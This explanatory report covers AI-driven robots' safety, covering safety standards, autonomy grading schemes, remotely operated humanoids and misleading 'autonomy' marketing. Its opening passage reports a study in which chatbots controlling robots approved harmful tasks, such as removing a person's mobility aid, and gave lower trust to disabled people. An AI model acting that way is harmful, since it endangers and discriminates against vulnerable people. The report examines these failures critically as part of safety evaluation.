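The "impossible" tasks included picking out criminals by their appearance, which no robot could do accurately. All four chatbots accepted one harmful task, removing a mobility aid from someone who uses it. A robot may move a wheelchair if its owner asks, but the task description didn't include the owner's permission. A run-time monitor that measures speed and distance couldn't distinguish moving a wheelchair with permission from moving it without.

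The researchers also calculated how likely two models were to choose each of several answers to questions about different people, such as how far a factory robot should trust a colleague. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as blind or paralysed. It also nearly always favoured asking a person without a disability to cook dinner over a person with one, whatever the disability. A robot run by such a model could treat two people differently for reasons its owner never intended or noticed.

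The study shows that these models could approve harmful actions, but no robot moved, and a single run can't establish how often the failures would occur. The strict pass mark makes sense for a machine that might receive millions of instructions, but it ignores wrongly refused tasks, so a chatbot that refused everything would have passed. ChatGPT and HuggingChat approved harmful tasks most often, and they were also the only two that never rejected an acceptable one. Asking the chatbots about acceptability as well as feasibility reduced wrong answers from about a fifth to an eighth, which suggests that the design of the whole system matters as well as the model.

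The tested models are now three years old, and were already almost two years old when King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) described such robots as "currently unsafe". The results can't show how often a model released in 2026 would fail, but they are a good reason to repeat the test. Rumaisa Azeem told Euronews, in *AI powered robots are unsafe for personal use scientists warn* (2025), that AI working with vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug.

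### The standards for industrial and balancing robots

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, requires companies to identify hazards, remove or reduce them by design, and provide safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. It doesn't require every movement to be predictable. The current edition, from 2025, has one part for robot makers and another for the companies that build robots into working systems. It also includes earlier guidance on separation distances and contact force.

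Many of these safety functions are usually required to have less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, which operating experience can hardly demonstrate. Even if Digit's 65,000 hours included no dangerous failure, the 3/p rule would support an upper limit of only about one dangerous failure in 22,000 hours. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the design, which uses duplicated circuits and parts with known reliability. They have no comparable method for a vision-language-action model, so they keep the safety function separate from it. *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an article by an EHS Today contributor, states this principle in its title.

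This is the Simplex design again, and it suits a fixed arm, which can safely stop.

ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, as ISO explained when it proposed a new standard for balancing robots. The standard for driverless industrial trucks also excludes these robots. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power.

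The standard is not finished. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a draft under consultation in the responsible committee. TecnoAndroid's article on Digit 5 also describes it as in committee review, with a vote by member countries still to come. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That points to publication around mid-2028, so Digit 5 could be on general sale before then.

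The standard will also cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It would not cover a humanoid folding towels in someone's home, even though a home has children, pets and clutter and no safety manager.

China has moved faster, with a different emphasis. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people and set performance minimums, including a 90% success rate for picking up rigid objects with one arm and 85% for soft or fragile ones. The standards should make manufacturers' claims easier to compare, but a robot that only just met the 90% minimum would complete 20 grasps in a row about 12% of the time.

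### Europe's rules on self-evolving behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation deals with unpredictable software more directly. It covers safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and applies from 20 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body* and RISE, a Swedish research institute. (Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* gives 14 January, the original date, which was later officially corrected.) The older Machinery Directive therefore still governed new machines in December 2026.

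The Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a machine with self-evolving behaviour within its defined task and space of movement, and to ensure that people can correct it at all times to keep it safe. It does not require anyone to predict the machine's next action. If software performs a safety function, the machine must also be able to record data about its safety decisions, and that data must remain available for a year.

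Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an independent body must take part if machine learning performs a safety function. For example, a camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops a robot arm when it sees one would need outside assessment. A learned policy that only loads parts would not trigger this requirement if a conventional laser scanner stops the arm. The rule therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety system, although a simple scanner may also stop the arm for a passing trolley.

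The term "self-evolving" clearly covers software that keeps learning after it is sold. It may not cover a network whose weights the manufacturer fixes before delivery. Such a network doesn't change in use, but it is just as hard to inspect.

In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states passed the Digital Omnibus, which took machinery out of the direct scope of the EU's AI Act. The stated purpose was to avoid duplication. According to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that workers may have weaker protection in the meantime.

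They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and doesn't brake, leaving no record from which to find the cause. Their concern about the delay is reasonable, but they go too far in suggesting that the Machinery Regulation has no rules for such software, since its recording requirement addresses the missing record. However, the AI Act's wider duties, such as those on the quality of training data, don't have a full replacement yet.

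Under Europe's new product liability rules, a person injured by a product sold after 9 December 2026 has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that a court may consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective.

### Are buyers and regulators too cautious?

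People who want faster deployment can point out that caution has drawbacks. Workers strain their backs and shoulders doing the jobs that companies want to give to humanoids, and a robot kept behind a fence can't do much of that work. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says a physical cage isn't practical where a robot shares aisles with people or must wait while someone changes a pallet. If no standard for robots that must balance to stay upright appears before 2028, buyers may reject useful machines because there is no agreed way to assess them.

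Laboratory tests can't replace experience on real production lines. ZhaoFeng's robots couldn't grip its parts steadily at first. They needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice, and then more data to cope with oil stains, changing light and people walking past. A company that waits for perfect reliability before deploying a robot in a factory may never collect the data needed to make the robot reliable. Human workers also make mistakes, and employers don't require proof that they will fail less than once in a million hours.

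The last argument relies on treating ordinary mistakes and dangerous failures as the same. A buyer can accept a robot that drops one part in fifty, as ZhaoFeng apparently does, and still demand a far lower chance that it will crush someone's hand. The million-hour figure applies to safety functions, not to ordinary mistakes. People also notice when a colleague is in pain and stop, without needing a separate circuit.

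The argument about experience is stronger, but it supports supervised pilots more than open deployment. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI, told Koetsier that developers of driverless cars spent billions and over a decade building systems to learn from unexpected failures, and that humanoid makers are about ten years behind. His company could profit from that view, but he is right that a polished demonstration gives little information about how a robot will handle rare and confusing situations, when it is most likely to hurt someone. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that research had been slow to take up the main safety standards, so even good laboratory results may not provide the evidence an assessor needs.

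Regulators and buyers seem too slow with some robots and about right with others. ISO 10218 does not prevent a company from using a learned policy on a fixed arm today if a separate system protects the people nearby, so companies that hold back are mostly making a commercial judgement about speed and errors. The delay is more harmful for balancing robots, because their makers have no agreed way to show that a safe design is safe. For homes, the current evidence favours waiting. Figure's robots failed to finish 44% of their trials by the company's own count, and a family has no safety fence and no trained operator to deal with failures.

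## How autonomy is defined, graded and marketed

Engineers, regulators and sellers all use the word "autonomous" differently, so a family that sees it in an advertisement for a home robot can't tell how much of the housework the robot does without help. Several groups have tried to replace the word with a grade, but their schemes measure different things, so the same machine can come near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

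### What the schemes measure

The best-known early scale came from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. In shortened form, they are:

1. The person decides everything and the computer only carries it out.
2. The computer lists the options.
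3. The computer lists the options and suggests one.
4. The computer chooses an action, which the person may or may not carry out.
5. The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
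9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

The scale measures who decides and how much the person is told, but not how hard the decision is. A thermostat that switches on the heating without telling anyone is at about level 8, while software that plots a route across Mars for people to approve is at level 5.

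The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes common rules for Europe's space agencies and companies, grades a spacecraft's autonomy in carrying out its mission from E1 to E4. At E1, people on the ground control the spacecraft in real time, except for basic safety functions. At E2, it carries out a stored list of timed commands. At E3, it can also respond to events, such as by running a different procedure when a reading crosses a limit. At E4, it receives goals and replans to meet them. The standard grades fault handling separately, so a spacecraft that can replan its own scientific work may still do no more than enter safe mode when something breaks.

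SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) summarises these levels by who is mainly in control. At levels 0 to 2 the person is in control, even if the car steers and brakes. At level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions but may prompt the person to take over. At level 4 it no longer needs someone to take over and may have no steering wheel, and at level 5 it can drive in all conditions. The level depends on what the maker requires of the driver, so a car that handles nearly every mile is still at level 2 if the driver has to watch the road throughout.

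NASA's 2018 taxonomy divides autonomy into 22 functions, such as hazard assessment, motion planning and fault diagnosis, without ranking them. The agency uses it to see where its technology and staff are weak. Driving across another planet may use six of these functions. NASA says the main aim of autonomy technology is to let a machine achieve goals without outside control, rather than to make it adaptive or "smart", so a camera that recognises every rock on Mars has no autonomy if it waits for a person after each picture.

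In his slides *Autonomous Systems*, Fong (2018), NASA's senior scientist for the subject, says an autonomous system must be self-directed, so that it can pursue a goal, and self-sufficient, so that it can do so alone. He notes that most robotic space missions rely on automation instead. He adds that either people or software can perform functions such as planning and diagnosis, and that an autonomous system may include people. For example, software that lets a crew work without mission control makes the crew more autonomous.

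Hobbs and colleagues, writing for a joint group from NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, have their own scheme for judging whether autonomous software is ready for use in space. It has two scores, each from 1 to 9, one of which is for technical readiness. In their example, a neural network that docks satellites is at level 2 when researchers train it on a simplified model. At level 7, a real satellite practises docking with a simulated one, so that nothing can collide.

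The other score measures trust. It starts with a designer who finds the software's performance acceptable, moves on to testers and then operators, and reaches 9 when the whole community of operators accepts and understands the software. A mismatch between the two scores indicates over-confidence in unready software or under-confidence in ready software. Neither score measures independence, so a modest program can reach 9 on both. The scheme is still a proposal and is not fully consistent. For example, level 7 describes the code as an early prototype, in the same words as level 3, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards.

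### One rover, several grades

The Perseverance rover's autonomy grade can differ widely from one scale to another. The grades here are rough judgements, because no official body has graded the rover on all these scales and SAE wrote its levels for cars on roads.

| What Perseverance does | Sheridan and Verplank | European standard | SAE, if it covered rovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a path from Earth without checking for obstacles | 1 | E2 | None fits |
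| Steers itself between waypoints | 7 | E3 | 4 |
| Schedules activities that people have listed | 7 | E3 or E4 | Not driving |
| Follows waypoints that Claude wrote and engineers approved | 5 for the waypoints | E2 for the waypoints | 4 for the steering |

No SAE level fits the blind drive, because each level assumes that either a person or the car is monitoring the road, and neither a person nor the rover does so during a blind drive on Mars. The planner's autonomy grade depends on whether a list of activities counts as a set of goals.

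In the last row, replacing a human route planner with an AI didn't raise the rover's grade. Claude, the AI model that planned two of the rover's routes, ran on Earth, and the European standard grades only what the spacecraft does itself. NASA's definition allows the ground team to be counted as part of the system, and a system defined that way could reasonably be described as more automated than before.

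NASA's taxonomy separates mission planning, which includes choosing goals, from activity planning, which means selecting and ordering activities within limits such as power. Perseverance's onboard planner mostly does activity planning, but an October 2026 headline in Aerospace America called it the "first autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet". *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026), written by three of the people behind the planner, uses the plainer description "on-the-spot scheduling decisions".

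The planner probably scores 8 on the readiness scale. It has run for three years, but level 9 requires success in several programmes, and the planner has flown on one rover.

### The objections to levels

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the autonomy scales the military had paid for. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, recommended giving them up. The task force thought autonomy levels drew designers' attention to the computer, when the important question was how the computer and its operators would share the work. It wanted designers to write down who would make each decision and how that would change during a mission. It also held that no system is fully autonomous, because people supervise every system at some point.

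A drone might take off by itself, let a pilot choose where it looks, and fly home by itself if the radio link fails. It might be at level 7 for take-off and level 1 for the search. The average, level 4, is wrong for both tasks, and a commander who reads "level 4" can't tell what the drone will do if the link fails.

Grading each task separately solves part of the problem. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aviation scale that gives a grade from 0 to 5 to each of five of a pilot's jobs, including navigating, communicating and managing the aircraft's systems. But the grades still don't account for conditions such as weather, and a drone that navigates well on a calm day may need a pilot in a storm.

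In its standard, SAE advises against using the word "autonomous" because people have come to use it for a vehicle's whole operation, which obscures whether the vehicle depends on communication or cooperation with outside entities. SAE also considers the word wrong in its legal sense of self-governing, because even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands. It also discourages the term "self-driving."

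Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, a magazine article on vertical flight, would keep the term "autonomy" but stop dividing it into levels. He argues that, for any single task, a machine is autonomous unless it has a supervisor who can and will step in. Autonomy therefore describes how someone uses a machine on a given occasion, and even a lift is autonomous if nobody supervises it. He would still allow levels of automation, with autonomy as the highest.

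A field test that Hobbs and colleagues mention supports him. When the European Space Agency tested a rover in Chile's Atacama Desert, the operators came to trust it over several days and gave it increasingly high-level tasks, so it worked more autonomously.

His definition has strange results, though. It makes Perseverance autonomous even when the rover blindly follows a path planned on Earth, because nobody can step in. Under NASA's definition, the rover is only automated in that case. His definition also makes the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 autonomous whenever its operator looked at a phone. That reflects how the car was actually being supervised, but not what Uber had decided was safe.

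### Why buyers and regulators keep using levels

The Defense Science Board was advising people who design systems, but people who choose between finished products or write laws about them have different needs. If an agency asks for an E3 spacecraft, every bidder knows that a list of timed commands won't be enough. California requires permits for testing cars at SAE level 3 and above, which would be hard to enforce if each maker described its system in its own words.

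The SAE levels work fairly well in law because they cover a single job, driving, and indicate whether the person may stop watching the road, which matters to drivers and courts. They would be less useful for a humanoid robot that might fold towels, carry a kettle and answer the door in one afternoon.

Some critics of vague language also propose levels. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper*, written for a panel that advises the United Nations' aviation agency, recommends describing automation by the system, the task and the context, and leaving autonomy out of the panel's work altogether. It also proposes developing a taxonomy of "Levels of Automation". Using both descriptions and levels is reasonable, because a regulator needs a short label to decide which rules apply and a longer description to decide whether a particular aircraft satisfies them.

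### The Remote Agent in the press

Publicity about autonomous systems has often described facts in misleading language. After the Remote Agent's flight on Deep Space 1, JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) announced that AI software could operate a distant spacecraft, as "scientists and science fiction buffs alike have long suspected". It described the software as able to "play doctor" to itself and quoted a researcher who had asked it to fly the probe "solo".

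In a military electronics magazine the same year, John McHale reported that NASA scientists went even further, calling the Remote Agent the precursor of "self-aware, self-controlled and self-operated robots". But he also quoted the Remote Agent's manager, Doug Bernard, who said that the software couldn't learn or replace a human. Bernard added that NASA's leaders weren't ready to give a program complete control of an expensive spacecraft.

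The software's real authority was closer to Bernard's description, since it controlled only part of the probe and one command from Earth could switch it off. The four failures it handled were simulated faults in the probe's equipment. The one serious real fault was in the Remote Agent's own code, and people diagnosed it. JPL credited the software with supplying "all the clues".

JPL also counted 29 hours of control in the first run, starting at 11 a.m. on the Monday. The plan was stuck for about the last nine of those hours.

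JPL's release disclosed the failure, including the bug, the pause that followed and the earlier runs on Earth that had not exposed it. A careful reader could have worked out most of the limits, but the talk of self-aware robots, taken alone, was a poor guide to what came next. The planner on Perseverance went into regular use 24 years later, and its designers deliberately made it simpler than the Remote Agent's.

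### Headlines about the AI-planned drives

The word "drive" can mean choosing a route or steering along it. In December 2025, Claude chose the route for the Perseverance rover, and the rover's own navigation software did the steering, as it had since 2021. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* does not distinguish the two in its headline, and says that the rover travelled 456 metres "without human control". It later explains the waypoints and the checks on Earth.

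Universe Today also overstated the checks, reporting that JPL tested the waypoints with a full-scale model of the rover, when JPL wrote that it had used a virtual replica. Space.com, in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, called the drive "fully planned by artificial intelligence" and said the planning involved no manual input. Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet* was full of jokes but more accurate, because it said the news was about route planning, not autonomous driving.

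JPL had encouraged the stronger reading by describing, in the subheading of its announcement, a safe route made "without the input of human route planners". That could be true of the first draft, but Anthropic, which makes and sells Claude, disclosed that JPL's engineers had supplied years of driving experience beforehand and changed part of the route afterwards. JPL's announcement didn't mention the changes.

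A headline about the rover's ordinary self-driving was also misleading. Landymore's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* covered the record drive of June 2025, but the rover had already been steering itself for four years. The article itself explains that people choose the destinations and plan each day's activities.

The exaggeration probably hurt nobody, because readers of these articles don't have to supervise a Mars rover. The risk is greater when some of the audience might buy the machine or work beside it.

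### Humanoids with a person at the controls

A person operating a humanoid robot remotely can make it look far more capable than its software is. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a hand at the edge of the picture that seemed to match the robot's movements. Musk added that the robot couldn't yet do this autonomously.

That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. Bloomberg reported that the robots had walked using their own software but that people had remotely controlled much of what else they did. The presentation hadn't made this clear, although the voice coming from one robot admitted that a human was assisting it when a guest asked.

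Remote operators control some robots in customers' homes. The company 1X began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, at $20,000 each. It told buyers they could book a 1X employee to guide the robot remotely through any chore it didn't know. Joanna Stern, who tried NEO for the *Wall Street Journal* before the launch, saw it do nothing on its own. With a person operating it, the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

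1X disclosed the arrangement, and its chief executive said that owners would have to approve each session and could keep the operator out of certain rooms. A buyer who read this knew roughly what to expect. Remote operation also gets the job done and produces recordings that the company can use for training. NEO may have become much more independent since its launch.

But the operator changes what an owner can predict and control. A robot run from elsewhere depends on a stranger's skill and on the internet connection, and two people can now give it orders. The company's costs also depend on how often the robots need help. Suppose one operator looks after ten robots, and each needs help 10% of the time at random. The chance that at least two need help at the same moment is

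1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.26

So about a quarter of the time, at least one robot would be waiting its turn in someone's kitchen. A robot that is "90% autonomous" may therefore need more staff than the figure suggests.

### Autonowashing

In *Autonowashing* (2020), Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with automated vehicles, introduced the title word for unverified or misleading claims that misrepresent how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. She modelled it on "greenwashing", which means making a product sound better for the environment than it is.

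Supervision is the right focus because a person who underestimates how much of it a machine needs may stop watching. Hobbs and colleagues review research suggesting that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes a mistake. An exaggerated name adds to the initial over-trust, and in a car the first mistake may come at motorway speed.

A 2019 survey suggests that a driver-assistance system's name affects what drivers think it can do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 American drivers about five systems, identified by name but not by maker. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. Those included Super Cruise, the only one of the five designed for hands-off driving at the time. The survey measured first impressions,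 so owners who have read the manual may behave differently.

### The case over Tesla's names

The most important legal test so far was in California. From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars needed an attentive driver then and still did in 2026.

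California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, a judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV agreed that the names broke state law but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and said it would suspend Tesla's sales only if the company did not deal with the name "Autopilot" within 60 days.

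Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it complied by no longer using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that there would be no suspension.

The remedy also suited Tesla's business. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that in January the company stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. This steered owners towards Full Self-Driving, which Tesla was about to sell only by subscription, at $99 a month. The remaining name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", suggests more autonomy than "Autopilot" did, although it includes a qualification in brackets. Newman would presumably object to it, since he calls "supervised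 autonomy" an oxymoron.

Four days before the department's announcement, Tesla had sued to overturn the decision. It argued that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous", the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) reports. The department replied that Tesla had agreed to stop the practice but was now challenging the decision, according to Creative Bloq's *Tesla insists it isn't guilty of false advertising*. The court does not seem to have ruled by late 2026.

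Tesla's argument has some force, because it did warn drivers. But drivers hear the name "Full Self-Driving" every day and may read the warning only once. Tesla could choose a name that doesn't require it to keep explaining that the car doesn't drive itself.

Customers who sued Tesla have had less success. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian buyers to bring their claims as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling did not decide whether Tesla misled anyone, but it suggests that regulators are better placed than buyers to police names such as "Full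 Self-Driving", because they can act on the advertisement itself.

### Two opposite pressures

Tesla sold customers software it called Full Self-Driving but said in court that its cars weren't autonomous. In letters to the California DMV that became public in 2021, it had also classed the system as SAE level 2, which meant that Tesla didn't need the state's permits for autonomous vehicles or have to report how often drivers took over.

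Companies that need customers or investors have good reason to make their machines sound independent, while anyone who needs permission to use a machine benefits from stressing its limits and human oversight. NASA's engineers, for example, at first sought only limited autonomy for AEGIS, the software that picks rocks for a rover's laser. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its operators initially let it carry out only some of the steps in planning an observation, then allowed more as their confidence grew, and only after that let it make the observation.

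Engineers sometimes have to impress one audience and reassure another in the same year. The Remote Agent's team needed to impress the public and the planners of future missions, and to reassure Deep Space 1's managers. Bernard did both in one article, saying that the technology would make new kinds of mission possible and that it couldn't replace a human.

Modest descriptions can mislead too. If a maker calls its system "driver assistance" to avoid reporting rules, the public doesn't get the figures that would show how well the system drives. Anyone judging how independent a robot is should therefore compare what its maker tells customers with what it tells regulators. Where the two differ, the statement to regulators is usually the better guide to what the maker will take responsibility for, though it may understate what the machine can do.

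### What a buyer should ask

A buyer can manage without a grade if the maker will answer specific questions, such as which functions the robot performs by itself. "It cleans the kitchen" is too vague, because the software might wipe the table while a remote operator loads the dishwasher. For Perseverance, a good answer would be that the rover steers between waypoints and schedules its activities, while people choose the destinations and the activities.

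The maker should also state which rooms, objects and lighting its performance tests covered, because a success rate from its own laboratory is a poor guide to how the robot will perform in a customer's home. It should also explain what the robot does in conditions the tests did not cover.

The intervention rate needs a clear definition, because makers can count help in several ways. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that staff at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive said that remote staff were helping the cars 2 to 4% of the time. Both figures could be true of the same cars, though the first makes them sound much less independent. A car that averages 10 miles an hour and gets 30 seconds of help every 4 miles, for example, is helped once every 24 minutes, or about 2% of the time. A buyer should ask how many interventions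 there are per job, how long they last, and whether the count includes help that the robot requested.

Finally, the buyer needs to know who may override the robot, how quickly, and whose order it follows if two people give it different ones. Some machines can override a person, as the F-16's recovery system does when it pulls the aircraft up. With a home robot, the buyer should find out whether the owner's stop button still works while a remote operator is connected.
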